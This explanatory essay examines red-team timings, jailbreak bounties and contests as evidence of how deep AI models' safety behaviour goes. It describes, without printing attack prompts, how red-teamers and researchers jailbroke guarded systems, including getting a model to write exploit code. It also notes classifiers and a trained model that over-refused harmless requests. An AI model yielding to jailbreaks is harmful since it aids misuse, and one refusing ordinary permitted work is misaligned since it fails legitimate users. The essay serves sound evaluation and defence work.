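# What red-team discovery rates and bug bounties show about how deep a model's safety behavior goes

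## What the measurements are and what "deep" safety behavior would mean

Red-team discovery rates measure how much work it takes to make an AI system give help that its developer meant it to refuse. Companies and governments attack systems and record how many hours an expert spends before an attack works, what share of automated attacks succeed, and how often outsiders win the prizes that developers offer for breaking a system. The figures are used mainly to judge protection against misuse, for instance by someone who wants a chatbot's help with a biological weapon or a cyberattack.

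Some systems have become much harder to break. The UK AI Security Institute's *Frontier AI Trends Report* describes a 40-fold difference in the expert time needed to break two leading systems released six months apart. The newer model may be more firmly set against causing harm, but the same difference could also appear if it had the same shallow habit of refusing with fewer gaps, or if the developer had put a filter in front of an unchanged model.

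### How a chatbot comes to refuse

Developers first train a language model on a huge body of text to predict the next token, which is a word or a piece of one. At this stage, the model has no particular tendency to refuse requests. Millière (2025) notes in *Normative Conflicts and Shallow AI Alignment* that if such a model is given the title of a dangerous manual, it will probably write the manual.

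Refusal comes from later training. Developers first show the model examples of instructions with good responses, which makes it helpful but does little to make it harmless. Then they train it on preferences, often through reinforcement learning from human feedback. In this method, they collect prompts likely to draw out bad behavior, sample several answers to each, and have people compare the answers. They train a second model to predict those judgments, then adjust the chatbot's parameters so that its answers score well with that model. They can repeat this cycle. Safety training is the part of this process that makes the model refuse harmful requests, and it changes the model itself.

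Other protections don't change the model itself. A classifier is a separate program that screens the model's inputs, outputs, or internal activity and blocks what it classifies as harmful. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) explains how Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, builds them. The company's researchers write down which kinds of content they allow and forbid (for example, they allow recipes for mustard but not for mustard gas). They then have Claude generate many examples in a wide range of languages and styles, and train the classifiers on them. Developers can also ban the accounts of people who repeatedly try to get harmful content.

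Most large developers now combine these measures. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), a notice about the safeguards on a model with advanced hacking skills, lists trained refusals, system-level classifiers, and the detection and disruption of abusers after the fact. The International AI Safety Report's *Second Key Update* (2025) calls this approach "defence-in-depth", which aims to limit the damage when any single safeguard fails.

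A tester might test either the bare model, which is the trained model without classifiers or other added safeguards, or the guarded system, which is the model plus everything the developer has put around it. Someone who reaches a commercial model over the internet is usually testing the guarded system. Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) tested seven such models for the research organization FAR.AI. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, they note that companies hosting their own models can, and usually do, add defenses beyond safety training.

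Two products that Anthropic released in June 2026 illustrate the difference. Both use the same underlying model. Claude Fable 5, for the general public, came with classifiers that hand requests about cybersecurity, biology or chemistry to a less capable model. Claude Mythos 5, for a small group of cyberdefenders and infrastructure providers, came without the cybersecurity safeguards but kept other protections. Because the underlying model is the same, any difference in how the two products handle a hacking request comes from the safeguards around it.

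### What testers count

Suppose a developer trains a chatbot never to reveal who committed the crime in a detective novel. When a reader asks for the culprit, the chatbot replies that it does not give away endings but can describe the opening chapters. A jailbreak is any input that gets the chatbot to name the culprit anyway. A universal jailbreak is a single method that works for most or all of the novels on a list.

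"No universal jailbreak found" means different things in different documents because testers define a universal jailbreak differently. In Anthropic's bounty on its prototype classifiers, a universal jailbreak had to draw detailed answers to all ten forbidden questions. Timm and colleagues required success on more than 75% of the requests in at least one of five areas of harm. A method that worked on nine requests out of ten would meet a 75% threshold but win nothing under Anthropic's rule. The UK AI Security Institute also considers quality, and defines universal jailbreaks as ones that extract answers about as accurate as those of a similarly capable model with no safeguards.

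Red-teaming is attacking a system, with permission, to find its flaws. A bug bounty is a standing offer to pay outsiders for flaws that meet stated conditions. Anthropic, for example, offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak of its prototype. If attackers record their hours, they can measure time-to-jailbreak, the working time needed to find a jailbreak that meets a set standard. *State of Jailbreaks* (Davies, 2025), a talk about the UK institute's attack work, uses this measure throughout, though Davies calls it "a pretty rough metric".

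Automated testing usually yields an attack success rate instead. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, define it as the fraction of attacks judged successful in drawing out undesirable behavior, and they show that this simple definition leaves many choices unstated. In the detective novel example, if an attacker tries each of twenty books five times and gets the culprit exactly once per book, the success rate is 20% counted by attempts and 100% counted by books. Both figures are correct, but comparing one system's rate per attempt with another's rate per book would be meaningless.

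Chouldechova and colleagues compare this to medicine, where no one would call a new treatment better because its two-year survival rate was higher than the old treatment's three-year rate. They ask that two attack success rates be compared only if both estimate quantities it makes sense to compare and both measure those quantities accurately. Testers therefore need to state what counts as success, which requests the attacker wants answered, and what knowledge and resources the attacker has. They also need to check the judge, the person or program that decides whether an answer was harmful, because its decisions only approximate the standard the testers care about.

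One important condition is whether the attacks are static, meaning fixed in advance, or adaptive, meaning they change in response to how the target behaves. Timm and colleagues limited their sweep to static attacks because of cost. They say adaptive attacks can be particularly effective against the best-defended systems, where static attacks tend to stop making progress.

### What would make refusal deep

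Researchers use "shallow" in several senses. *Beyond Shallow Alignment* (2026) traces the term to Qi and colleagues, who call safety training shallow when it mostly affects the first few tokens of a reply, so that an attacker who gets past those tokens gets past the defense. *Refusal Reads Only a Slice of What the Model Knows* (2026) calls refusal shallow when it depends on one small internal signal of harm and uses little of what the model represents about right and wrong. Millière means something closer to a failure of judgment. He argues that preference training instills separate habits of being helpful and being harmless, and that when a prompt sets the two against each other, its wording determines which one the model follows. He asks for a model that can notice such a conflict in a new context, weigh the competing norms, resolve the conflict on principle, and act on its conclusion.

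For interpreting attack data, it is useful to define a deep disposition behaviorally, as a tendency to refuse harm that holds in situations unlike those used in training. This definition leaves open whether the model has values in any richer sense. It also fits *On-Policy Consistency Training Improves LLM Safety with Minimal Capability Degradation* (2026), which describes jailbreaks as failures of invariance, where the model's answer changes with the surface form of a request even though the harmful intent stays the same.

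Test prompts can differ from the training prompts by a little or a lot, and many published robustness results come from prompts that differ only a little. That consistency study trained on 100 harmful requests with their jailbroken versions, then tested on 100 new requests that used the same style of attack. *CHASE* (2026), which trains an attacking model against a defending one, raises a similar objection to earlier defenses, which were typically trained and tested on the same family of attacks. Working against an unfamiliar family of attacks is a harder test for a defense, and working on a category of harm that nobody had worked on would be harder still.

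Deep safety behavior also has to distinguish harmful requests from harmless ones. The defending model in *CHASE* held up against attacks outside its training, but it also refused harmless fiction and role-play because attackers often use those framings. A model that resists attacks by refusing all fiction and role-play has learned to avoid those framings rather than to recognize harmful requests.

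A single observed refusal is weak evidence of any of this. Kapoor, Fortes and colleagues (2026), in *Refusal Is Not Robustness*, took four small open-weight models, meaning models whose parameters anyone can download and alter, and gave them 100 harmful requests. With each model always producing its likeliest next token, all four refused everything. A model's reply is one path through a branching tree of possible replies, however, and each path has a probability. For a request $x$, the quantity of interest is the total probability of the harmful replies:

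$$H(x) = \sum_{y \text{ harmful}} p(y \mid x)$$

The full tree is too large to compute, so the researchers followed only its likelier branches for a limited number of tokens. Two Qwen models scored 0.004 and a Mistral model scored 0.211, about fifty times as much, although all three had the same perfect record of refusals. The researchers then wrapped the requests in 18 known jailbreak templates and took the highest score from any template. The Mistral model rose to 0.782 and the two Qwen models to about 0.91. Because the models that had looked safest on the plain requests were more exposed to jailbreaks, there is good reason to test depth outside the situations that training covered, as safe behavior in those situations may not extend to others.

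Safety training can carry over to situations unlike the training material, at least for some kinds of behavior. On its Alignment Science Blog, Anthropic compares two ways of training a model out of misconduct it commits on its own initiative. Training on ethical dilemmas much like those in the test lowered the model's misconduct score on that test but did not improve its results on separate checks the researchers had held back. Training on documents about the company's written principles for Claude, along with stories of AIs behaving admirably, improved behavior even in situations quite unlike those documents and stories. The two models would have been hard to tell apart from the original test alone.

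### Three explanations for a rise in attacker effort

A new system might take far longer to break than the old one because the model has a deeper disposition to refuse harm. Or the disposition may be unchanged, and inputs that defeat it may be rarer but work as well as ever once an attacker finds one. Or the developer may have added safeguards outside the model. In the detective example, the first chatbot has come to avoid spoilers of every sort, the second has a developer who has blocked last year's tricks one at a time, and the third has a separate program that deletes culprits' names.

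| What the tester does | Deeper disposition | Sparser flaws | Outside safeguards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reruns old attacks | They fail | They fail | They fail on the guarded system and still work on the bare model |
| Tries new kinds of attack | Most fail, and the rest work on only some requests | Most miss, but one that hits works on nearly every request | They fail only where a safeguard catches them |
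| Tries harms that nobody specially defended | Refusals improve | Little change | No change |
| Tests the bare model | It improves | It improves, mainly against known attacks | No change |

No single row distinguishes all three explanations. Testing the bare model separates outside safeguards from the other two, but training against known tricks also improves the bare model, so an improvement there does not show that its safety behavior is deep. New kinds of attack can distinguish a deeper disposition from sparser flaws, but only without a classifier, because a good classifier may stop an unfamiliar attack that would have worked on the model itself. The most informative experiment is therefore to try a new kind of attack on the bare model, which outsiders can rarely do with a commercial system.

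Gains confined to one category of harm are ambiguous in another way. Davies says his team took about five hours to jailbreak one model on biological misuse and about ten minutes on other harmful requests. A general disposition against harm should produce more even results. Davies attributes gains like these to targeted investment, which he says might mean separate classifiers or extra training, and either would produce this pattern.

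Newer models may also do better simply because they have seen the test questions, which would be a special case of sparser flaws. *SoK* (2026), a review of jailbreak robustness, tests this by training older models on the benchmark data. The older models improved, but the newest models stayed well ahead, and the review attributes most of the difference to better data, several stages of safety training and red-teaming. Leaked questions therefore probably don't explain most of the gap. Red-teaming followed by repair could still either deepen a disposition or just make flaws rarer.

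More than one explanation can hold at once, and this is probably true of the big commercial systems, because a developer that trains its model harder before a release tends to improve its classifiers for the same release. It therefore makes sense to ask how much of a rise each explanation accounts for.

### How much a result counts

A result supports one explanation over another only as far as the result is likelier under the first than under the second. In symbols, with $D$ for a deeper disposition, $S$ for sparser flaws and $R$ for the result:

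$$\frac{P(D \mid R)}{P(S \mid R)} = \frac{P(D)}{P(S)} \times \frac{P(R \mid D)}{P(R \mid S)}$$

On the left are the odds between the two explanations after the result has come in. They equal the odds beforehand multiplied by the likelihood ratio, the last term. (The formula compares the explanations as rivals; where both are partly true, the same reasoning applies to how much each contributes.)

In an invented example, a tester tries one new kind of attack on a bare model. If the disposition is deep, the attack has an 80% chance of failing, a 15% chance of working on a few requests and a 5% chance of working on nearly all of them. If the flaws are merely sparse, most new attacks still fail, and the chances are 65%, 5% and 30%. One failed attack is therefore weak evidence of depth, favoring it by only 80 to 65, though five unrelated new kinds of attack, all failing, would favor it by nearly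 three to one. Near-total success favors sparse flaws by six to one. Partial success favors depth by three to one, so an attack that works on a few requests can be stronger evidence of depth than one that fails outright.

OpenAI reports that its Astra model refused 91.5% of requests in a set of cybersecurity jailbreak tests, against 59% for an earlier model, and attributes the gain to new training techniques. If that is right, outside safeguards did not produce it. Whether the result shows a deeper disposition depends on how closely the test attacks resemble those used in training, since a model with sparser flaws would also do well on familiar attacks. OpenAI also reruns jailbreaks from earlier test periods to check that its safeguards still cover them. That is sound engineering, but all three explanations predict that a guarded system will pass, so passing does not help distinguish between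 them.

Clean results need the same care. Six days after publishing the *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), OpenAI added a caution that the absence of observed failures does not establish reliability across settings. A search would be expected to find nothing if the model's safe disposition were deep, but also if its flaws were too rare for that search to hit. How strongly a clean result favors the deep disposition depends on how long and how skillfully the testers searched.

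## Timed attacks by expert red-teamers

The 40-fold figure comes from a comparison that the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, published in December 2025. Its red team broke the older of the two systems in 10 minutes and took more than 7 hours to break the newer one.

### Ten minutes and seven hours

In both tests, the expert was looking for a universal jailbreak for biological misuse requests, which are among the most heavily defended. The UK AI Security Institute counted an attack as a success if it got the system to comply with a high share of harmful requests that it had been trained to refuse. The two successful attacks did about equally well by this standard but differed in how much work they took to find. The institute adds that compliance is an imperfect measure of danger, because a compliant answer may be inaccurate or useless to a novice.

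The two tests also required different work. Davies, who leads the red team, says his team used a public attack it already knew about on the older system but had to develop a new one for the newer system. The 10 minutes is therefore roughly how long it takes to look up and apply a known attack, and the 7 hours is how long it takes to invent one. We don't know how long an expert would have needed to invent an attack on the older system, because nobody had to try. If that would also have taken 7 hours, the older system's developer could have matched the newer system's time by blocking one public attack, without changing how the model handled any other harmful request.

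That is an extreme case. Many attacks were public by 2025, and the developers of a system that resists all of them have probably closed many gaps. But a deeper safety disposition, fewer flaws, or safeguards outside the model would each have stopped the 10-minute jailbreak.

Anthropic's draft scale for the severity of cyber jailbreaks grades four things, including "discoverability", or how easily an attacker can get hold of the technique. A public technique receives the full score for discoverability, and one that takes months of specialist work receives zero. A jailbreak's score can therefore rise overnight because someone posts it online, even though the model has not changed. Time-to-jailbreak can likewise fall without any change to the model, because red-teamers can look up the posted technique instead of inventing one.

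The UK AI Security Institute credits the progress to several changes companies made at around the same time. They adopted new safety training, such as OpenAI's Deliberative Alignment, which teaches a model to reason about written safety rules before it answers. They also added real-time monitoring, such as Anthropic's classifiers, and put more effort into finding universal jailbreaks and fixing them quickly. The training might deepen the model's own disposition to behave safely, while the monitoring is a safeguard outside the model and the find-and-fix work mostly makes flaws rarer. Because the time red-teamers need to find a jailbreak is measured on the whole system, it doesn't show how much each change contributed.

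How widely the new attack worked may be more informative than how long it took to find. After 7 hours, the expert had an attack that worked about as well on the newer system as the public attack had on the older one. Failures that are harder to find but just as complete once found fit sparse flaws better than a deep disposition. This evidence is limited, though, because the testers were searching for a universal jailbreak. They would have passed over any attack that worked on only a few requests, and the published result does not include a count of those. The same caution applies to the institute's finding of a universal jailbreak in every system it has tested, because a long enough search for total failures may find one even in a model whose failures are mostly partial.

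### How much two timings can show

Even if both times had measured the same kind of work, each would be a single measurement, and search times depend partly on luck. The simplest way to model that luck is to assume that the chance of success in the next minute is the same however long the expert has already searched. Search times then follow an exponential distribution. If a system took two hours to break on average, about 8% of searches would end within 10 minutes and about 3% would last more than 7 hours, so one system could produce both of the institute's figures.

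Let $t_A$ and $t_B$ be the observed times for the older and newer systems, and $\mu_A$ and $\mu_B$ the true averages that many repeated searches would give. The observed ratio is the true ratio multiplied by a luck factor $R$:

$$\frac{t_B}{t_A} = \frac{\mu_B}{\mu_A} \times R, \qquad P(R \le r) = \frac{r}{1+r}$$

The formula on the right holds because $R$ is the ratio of two independent exponential variables with the same average. It puts $R$ below 1/39 in 2.5% of cases and above 39 in another 2.5%. Seven hours is 42 times 10 minutes, so the 95% interval for the true ratio runs from 42/39 to 42 × 39, or from about 1.1 to 1,600. The newer system was probably harder to break, but under this assumption the data are consistent with it being twice as hard or a thousand times as hard.

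Repeated timings would narrow the range quickly. If the ratio of the two averages stayed at 42, the intervals would be:

| Timings of each system | 95% interval for the true ratio |
|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 to 1,600 |
| 3 | 7 to 240 |
| 5 | 11 to 160 |
| 10 | 17 to 100 |

Expert search isn't really memoryless. An expert learns from failed attempts which defenses are in place and what triggers them, so the chance of success may rise as the hours pass. It may also fall once the expert runs out of promising ideas. Suppose a jailbreak requires getting past four obstacles in turn, each taking a memoryless search of the same average length. Total times would then vary less, because good and bad luck would partly cancel across the obstacles, and the interval from one timing of each system would shrink to about 9 to 190.

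Known attacks can shorten the search. A sensible tester tries them first, so discovery times will tend to fall into two clusters, with some searches ending in minutes and the rest taking hours. Because an average across both clusters describes neither, it would be more useful to report how often at least one known attack works, and separately how long discovery takes when none does.

Repeated timings would reveal these patterns and reduce the error, but they are hard to collect. An expert who has broken a system already knows an attack that works, so timing the same person again doesn't measure how long it takes to find one, unless the developer blocks the first attack, which changes the system. Using new experts avoids this problem, but they differ in skill, so a study would need enough of them to separate the effect of the tester's skill from the difficulty of the system. Few people have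 the right skills, which is probably one reason public timings are usually single measurements.

### Where the extra hours appear

The British government described the change as one "between model generations" in *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*. But the institute's own description refers only to two leading systems, without naming them or saying that the same company made both. When Davies and his team attacked the latest models from different providers, some took about 30 minutes and some about 5 hours. If the two systems came from different companies, a tenfold difference could therefore have existed without any progress over time.

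According to the UK AI Security Institute, some very recent systems could still be broken with basic, widely available jailbreaks, while others took many hours of specialist work. The institute attributes the difference mainly to how much effort a company puts into building and testing defenses, and to which of its products get the best ones. A model's general ability had almost no relation to its robustness in the institute's data. Other testers have also found large gaps between companies. In *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), the cost of a reliable jailbreak varied more than a hundredfold among the four models.

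The gap within a single model is better evidence of how deep its safety behavior goes. Davies reports five hours for biology and ten minutes for other harms, a factor of 30, which is nearly as large as the gap between the two systems six months apart. The same team attacked the same model in both cases. A difference that large fits a targeted defense of biology better than a general disposition against harm.

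Someone who believes in the general disposition could answer that biological weapons are worse than most other things people ask about. A person of good character might absolutely refuse to help with a plague but be talked into writing something rude, and a model with sound judgment might be similarly uneven. Biology may also be easier to defend for a reason unrelated to depth. The UK AI Security Institute points out that when a category of misuse has few legitimate applications, a developer can block more of it without hindering useful work.

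Both points have some force, and a fair test would compare requests with similarly severe harms and similar legitimate uses. Still, the institute found unevenness that severity does not easily explain. Within a single category of misuse, some malicious requests needed a jailbreak while others got a direct answer. This pattern is easier to explain if the defenses were built around particular examples than if they reflect a considered judgment about harm.

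There is also direct evidence that safeguards outside the model blocked some biological misuse attacks. OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that experts tested the model with biological misuse requests before its release in April 2026, and that sustained effort got the model itself to fail. A separate classifier identified the most serious of these jailbreaks, and the final system blocked them. Someone timing attacks on the whole system would have recorded a strong defense even though the model itself had failed.

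How quickly an attack succeeds also depends on the attacker's access. In the UK AI Security Institute's tests, red-teamers broke open-weight models very quickly, in about the same time as the less well-defended closed systems, because anyone who has the parameters can train the refusals away with little effort and switch off any added monitor. To compare providers, categories and kinds of access, the institute used the stricter standard, which required answers nearly as accurate as an unprotected model's. The headline comparison counted only compliance, so its 7 hours can't be compared directly with the 5 hours for biology.

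### Timings from 2026

Later timings mostly concern hacking. OpenAI reports that the institute's testers developed a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5's cyber safeguards in six hours of expert work. The jailbreak worked on every malicious cyber request that OpenAI had supplied, including when the model carried out tasks over many turns. OpenAI then updated the safeguards several times, so the six-hour figure applies to an earlier version. The institute couldn't check whether the final setup worked because the version OpenAI provided had a configuration problem.

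Six hours is far longer than the ten minutes that Davies gave for harms outside biology the year before, though the two figures may not cover the same requests. If protection did spread from biology to hacking, it spread to an area where OpenAI says it had built up layers of monitoring and refusals over its three previous models. Targeted defense would produce the same pattern, because protection would grow in each category as the company worked on it. A general disposition could still be developing as well, and testing harms that no company had worked on would be the way to look for it.

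GPT-5.6 followed in July, and its testing came closer to a repeated measurement. The institute reported jailbreaks, OpenAI improved the system in response, and the institute attacked again. In every round the testers found universal jailbreaks for hacking, often within hours, and OpenAI says these appeared to leave the model's hacking ability intact. OpenAI worked on blocking each reported attack before launch, but the institute expected more testing to turn up similar ones. This is better evidence than a single timing because it shows that testers could still find new attacks after OpenAI blocked earlier ones. If only a handful of flaws had existed, a few rounds of repair should have made the search much longer. OpenAI has not published a separate time for each round, so we don't know whether the search got somewhat longer.

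OpenAI put much of its effort for GPT-5.6 into the safeguards around the model. It reports that in tests of the model alone, the share of safe responses to the most severe biology requests fell from 95.8% for GPT-5.5 to 94.3% for GPT-5.6, while the model needlessly refused harmless biology questions less often. A company can evidently strengthen its outer safeguards while the model's own refusals stay the same or get slightly worse, and a longer time-to-jailbreak would hide this.

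OpenAI says it invested further in the model itself with GPT-6 Astra, in September 2026. The results on the bare model are the best evidence so far of an improvement in more than one category. OpenAI reports that on a fixed set of jailbreak prompts, the rate of successful refusals for severe biology requests rose from 10.3% with GPT-5.6 to 98.2% with Astra, and the rate for moderately serious requests about violence rose from 21.6% to 94.7%. Half of the prompts came from an attacking model that wasn't used to produce the training data. Astra also did better than its predecessors against adaptive attackers quite different from those used in training.

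Such even gains across biology, violence and hacking are more likely if the model's disposition has deepened than if OpenAI had only defended biology. But OpenAI's policies already cover all three harms, so separate training on each could also produce even gains. The jump is also large partly because OpenAI chose prompts designed to break its earlier models, so those models were bound to score badly.

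None of these figures for Astra measures how long an expert took to find a jailbreak. The closest evidence is OpenAI's report that four private red-teaming organizations looked for jailbreaks that would unlock forbidden behavior without making the model less capable, and that none found one that met the criteria. Statisticians call such a result censored, meaning that the time needed is longer than the time spent, by an unknown amount. OpenAI doesn't say how many expert hours went into the search, so it is hard to tell how strong the result is. OpenAI's own automated searches, which could use the model's private reasoning and the internal safeguard policies, did find new jailbreaks that elicited help with developing exploits, and OpenAI then added protections against them.

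Anthropic reported a similar negative result that month for Claude Fable 5.1, saying it had found no evidence of a jailbreak of critical severity. Critical is the highest of the five bands on its draft scale, so the statement does not rule out less severe jailbreaks. The company had also chosen a wide "safety margin" for this model's classifiers, so they block some harmless and borderline requests as a precaution. Widening the margin should make attacks slower to find, but it also hinders legitimate users, and it does not change the model's disposition.

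### When the attackers improve

All these times depend on the attacker as well as the target. As a rough approximation:

$$\text{hours needed} = \frac{\text{difficulty of the defense}}{\text{speed of the attacker}}$$

If a team becomes twice as fast in a year and still needs 7 hours to break the newest system, the defense has become twice as hard to beat even though the recorded time is the same. The 42-fold ratio may likewise understate how much harder the defense became, because the institute's team had six more months of practice when it attacked the newer system.

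Attackers have probably become faster. Davies says that each time defenders made progress, his team came up with more sophisticated attacks, and he expects this to continue wherever dedicated adversaries keep trying. OpenAI uses many of the same outside testers from one launch to the next, and says they build up knowledge of its policies and safeguards. This experience makes them better at finding flaws, so their results are less reliable for comparing one model with the next.

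Automation also lets experts make far more attempts per hour than they could by hand. In February 2026, UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI* (2026) describes the red team sending thousands of automated prompts to a chatbot that had at first refused a dangerous request, until it complied. "Six hours of expert work" in 2026 may therefore represent a much larger search than it would have in 2024. Measuring effort in computing time doesn't make the results comparable either, because the attacking programs also improve. OpenAI says its newer ones allow more effective testing for the same amount of computing.

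The access testers get has a similar effect. During the GPT-5.6 tests, the institute's team could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy, and immediately see how the classifiers had labeled each attempt. Real attackers have none of this, as OpenAI notes, and would presumably have needed longer. A developer that gives its testers more access before each launch could therefore record shorter attack times even as its defenses got stronger.

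Public knowledge can also make a system easier to attack after its release. The UK AI Security Institute expects that a novice would need far longer than its expert did to develop an attack like the 7-hour one. Once someone publishes such an attack, though, a novice can look it up and use it within minutes unless the developer has blocked it. An old system can therefore look weaker than a new one partly because people have had longer to study it. Testing each system at the same age would reduce this bias, although general attack techniques would still have accumulated between the tests.

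A more direct remedy is to time the old system again. If today's team attacks both the old and the new system with the same tools and access, the team's speed affects both times and largely cancels out of the ratio. The testers would need to set aside published attacks on either system, so that both times measure discovery. Half of them should start with the old system and half with the new one, since what they learn on one will help them with the other. The developer would also have to keep the old system available with its original safeguards. Companies often retire old models and update classifiers without changing the model's name, so someone has to plan for this before the first test.

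## Bug bounties and public attack contests

The time one expert takes to find a successful attack depends heavily on that expert's skill and luck. A bounty spreads the search over dozens or hundreds of people with different ideas, so one person's bad luck matters less. But the developer can't make anyone try hard, and the result depends on who takes part and what counts as success.

### Anthropic's first bounty

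Anthropic ran the first bounty on its prototype classifiers with HackerOne, a company that manages such programs. It invited 405 of 800 applicants, including professors, experienced red-teamers and newcomers, and estimates that 183 actively participated. Participants had two months to try to get Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with the classifiers switched on, to answer ten forbidden questions about chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. An answer passed if it had at least half as much relevant detail as a version of the model without safety training typically gave. For most of the program, participants could submit a set of answers, learn which had passed, and try once more.

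Nobody answered all ten questions with one method. Anthropic's figure of more than 3,000 hours is the low end of its estimate, which was 4,720 hours with a 90% interval of 3,242 to 7,417. Anthropic still paid out $95,000, or about $20 per estimated hour, because rewards depended on the number of questions answered.

Many attacks partly worked. Nine of the 113 reports showed the model answering more than six questions. When Anthropic counted only answers as detailed as the unprotected model's, no report had more than five, and no participant had more than six across all their reports. The easiest question was answered in over 30 reports and the hardest in only four.

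Anthropic cares most about universal jailbreaks because building a weapon takes many steps. In a simple model, it assumes that an attacker has a 60% chance of getting a detailed answer at each step and otherwise gets partial information. The 60% figure is based on its most successful red-teamer. With ten independent steps, the chance of getting a detailed answer at every step is $0.6^{10}$, or about 0.6%.

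When Anthropic replayed a sample of the bounty's prompts, the classifiers accounted for nearly all of the protection. We can therefore learn a lot about the classifiers from the bounty, but little about Claude. The partial successes would have been a fairly good sign about Claude's disposition if it had faced these attacks without the classifiers, but the classifiers may have recognized some subjects better than others.

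Even as a test of classifiers, the result involved some judgment calls. Anthropic found that the best-scoring entrants had mostly exploited the grading, for instance with long answers that collected points through volume, so some of the nine best reports are probably weaker than their scores suggest. In the other direction, one report seemed to contain a universal jailbreak, but Anthropic didn't count it because the classifier had correctly flagged the answer and an implementation error had then let up to 128 more tokens through. Excluding it makes sense in a test of classifiers, but a real attacker could benefit from a failure in any part of the system.

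The prototype also refused about 44% of the traffic on Claude.ai, Anthropic's chat service, which made it unusable as a product. A filter that blocks that much will stop many attacks along with harmless requests.

### The public demo

In February 2025, Anthropic ran a week-long public demo with eight questions about chemical weapons. It counted 339 participants, who together sent more than 300,000 messages and spent about 3,700 hours. Nobody passed all eight questions in the first five days, but four participants did in the last two.

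HackerOne's *How Anthropic's Jailbreak Challenge Put AI Safety Defenses to the Test* reports that four teams shared $55,000. Anthropic judged that one of the four had a universal jailbreak. A second was borderline because the entrant had to adapt the method for some questions and supply parts of the last answer. The other two passed every question with methods that Anthropic didn't consider universal. Anthropic had promised $30,000 in prizes and added more for the two finishers who had not won one.

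It would be easy to conclude that the defense had become weaker, but almost everything else had changed too:

| | First bounty | Public demo |
|---|---|---|
| Classifiers | Prototype that refused about 44% of ordinary traffic | Came after improvements that cut the extra refusals to 0.38 percentage points |
| Questions | Ten, on four kinds of weapon | Eight, on chemical weapons |
| Entrants | 183 active, chosen from applicants | 339, open to the public |
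| Feedback | One retry after grading, for most of the program | An automatic grader that entrants could rerun |
| Effort | About 4,700 hours over two months | About 3,700 hours in a week |
| Universal jailbreaks | None | One, plus a borderline case |

Several of these changes made the demo easier to beat. Classifiers that let more harmless requests through usually let more attacks through too, and the demo had eight questions instead of ten. The automatic grader probably helped entrants a lot. Anthropic points out that a real attacker could check an answer about a weapon only by trying to follow it, which is much slower. Anthropic also left the classifiers unchanged all week, while in normal use it could have investigated suspicious accounts and fixed weaknesses as they appeared. On the other hand, entrants had only a week, and the classifiers had to cover only one kind of weapon.

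Luck could also account for the difference. If both systems were equally hard to break, with one universal jailbreak found per 3,700 hours of work on average, participants would still have found none in the first bounty's 4,720 hours about 28% of the time.

The grading was also imperfect. The grader, a Claude model, refused to grade about 1% of all submissions and 10% of submissions for the fourth question. Anthropic calculated that 0.26% of submissions would have had a different outcome on a second run, and it re-graded the work of the two people who passed seven questions but not the eighth. Only four people finished, so even a small error rate could have changed the main result.

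### From weapons to hacking

In May 2025, Anthropic (2025) raised the top reward to $25,000 and moved the target to Claude 3.7 Sonnet with updated, unreleased classifiers. The program was invitation-only and included people from the first bounty and new applicants. When it ended, Anthropic moved the participants to a similar program on Claude Opus 4, without announcing how many jailbreaks they had found. It also began accepting reports of universal jailbreaks found on public forums that related to biological threats, so it could learn of attacks by people it had not invited.

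In 2026 Anthropic ran a bounty with Gray Swan, a company that organizes attack contests, and the results are published. Entrants had to get Claude to carry out offensive hacking tasks. Anthropic chose tasks that its earlier models could usually complete, so that if Claude failed, the cause would be the safeguards and not a lack of skill.

In the public part of the bounty, people attacked Claude Opus 4.8, which was protected by nearly the same safeguards as the new Claude Fable 5. By June 5, they had made about 100,000 attempts, which Anthropic equates to roughly 1,000 hours. They found no universal jailbreak, but they did find two jailbreaks that each worked on a single task. Both tasks were among the simpler ones, which also had more legitimate uses. In the private part, vetted entrants attacked Fable 5, and none of their 2,000 submissions succeeded.

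The private result adds little evidence, because if jailbreaks had been as rare there as in the public part, at two per 100,000 attempts, 2,000 submissions would have had only about a 4% chance of producing one. In its launch announcement for Fable 5, Anthropic cited over 1,000 hours of bounty testing without a universal jailbreak as evidence that the new model's classifiers are robust. Most of that testing was on Opus 4.8, which has similar classifiers, so the result applies reasonably well to Fable 5's classifiers but not to the disposition of the model behind them.

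Entrants also worked under limits that a real attacker might avoid. They had no direct programming access to the model, which ruled out highly automated attacks, and they couldn't return to an earlier point in a conversation after a block.

Paid specialists got further against much the same safeguards. The UK AI Security Institute's red team developed a jailbreak that worked on single hacking questions in a few hours. In about two more days, the team extended it to multi-step tasks, though it couldn't yet get the model to complete long tasks reliably. The institute warned against treating these times as a measure of Fable 5's relative robustness, because the team was adapting its methods to a new kind of test. Trajectory Labs, a private testing company, spent five days adapting an earlier attack until it got Opus 4.8 with Fable's safeguards to exploit a flaw in the Firefox browser. An hour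 of work by one of these specialists evidently achieves more than an average hour in a public bounty, so the total hours spent by a crowd can overstate how thorough a search was.

### After the launch

The most consequential finding about Fable 5 came from outside the bounty. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) describes how Amazon researchers got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. On June 12, three days after the launch, the US government responded to the researchers' report with export controls, and Anthropic suspended the model until July 1.

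Anthropic classed the Amazon finding as a minor jailbreak because the method had reached only into the classifiers' safety margin. Every other model Anthropic tried could produce the same exploit demonstration. Anthropic then trained a new classifier that blocks the method in over 99% of cases but also flags more harmless coding requests.

On Anthropic's draft severity scale, a jailbreak that gives an attacker nothing beyond existing tools gets the lowest rating, however it works. Anthropic's example is Log4Shell, a software flaw from 2021. A jailbreak that got a model to find the flaw would have been serious then but would rate zero today, because every scanner now detects it. This makes sense for deciding what to fix first, but, as with discoverability, the rating can change while the model's behavior stays the same. We can't tell from the severity rating whether a model that complies with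 a harmless but forbidden request would also comply with a dangerous one.

Anthropic responded similarly to a researcher who publicly claimed a jailbreak. SecurityWeek reports that the company said overcoming the model's refusals does not disable the separate safeguards, that some of the researcher's examples hadn't come from Fable 5, and that the rest contained only general public information. The first point does not establish how easily the model's own refusals fail.

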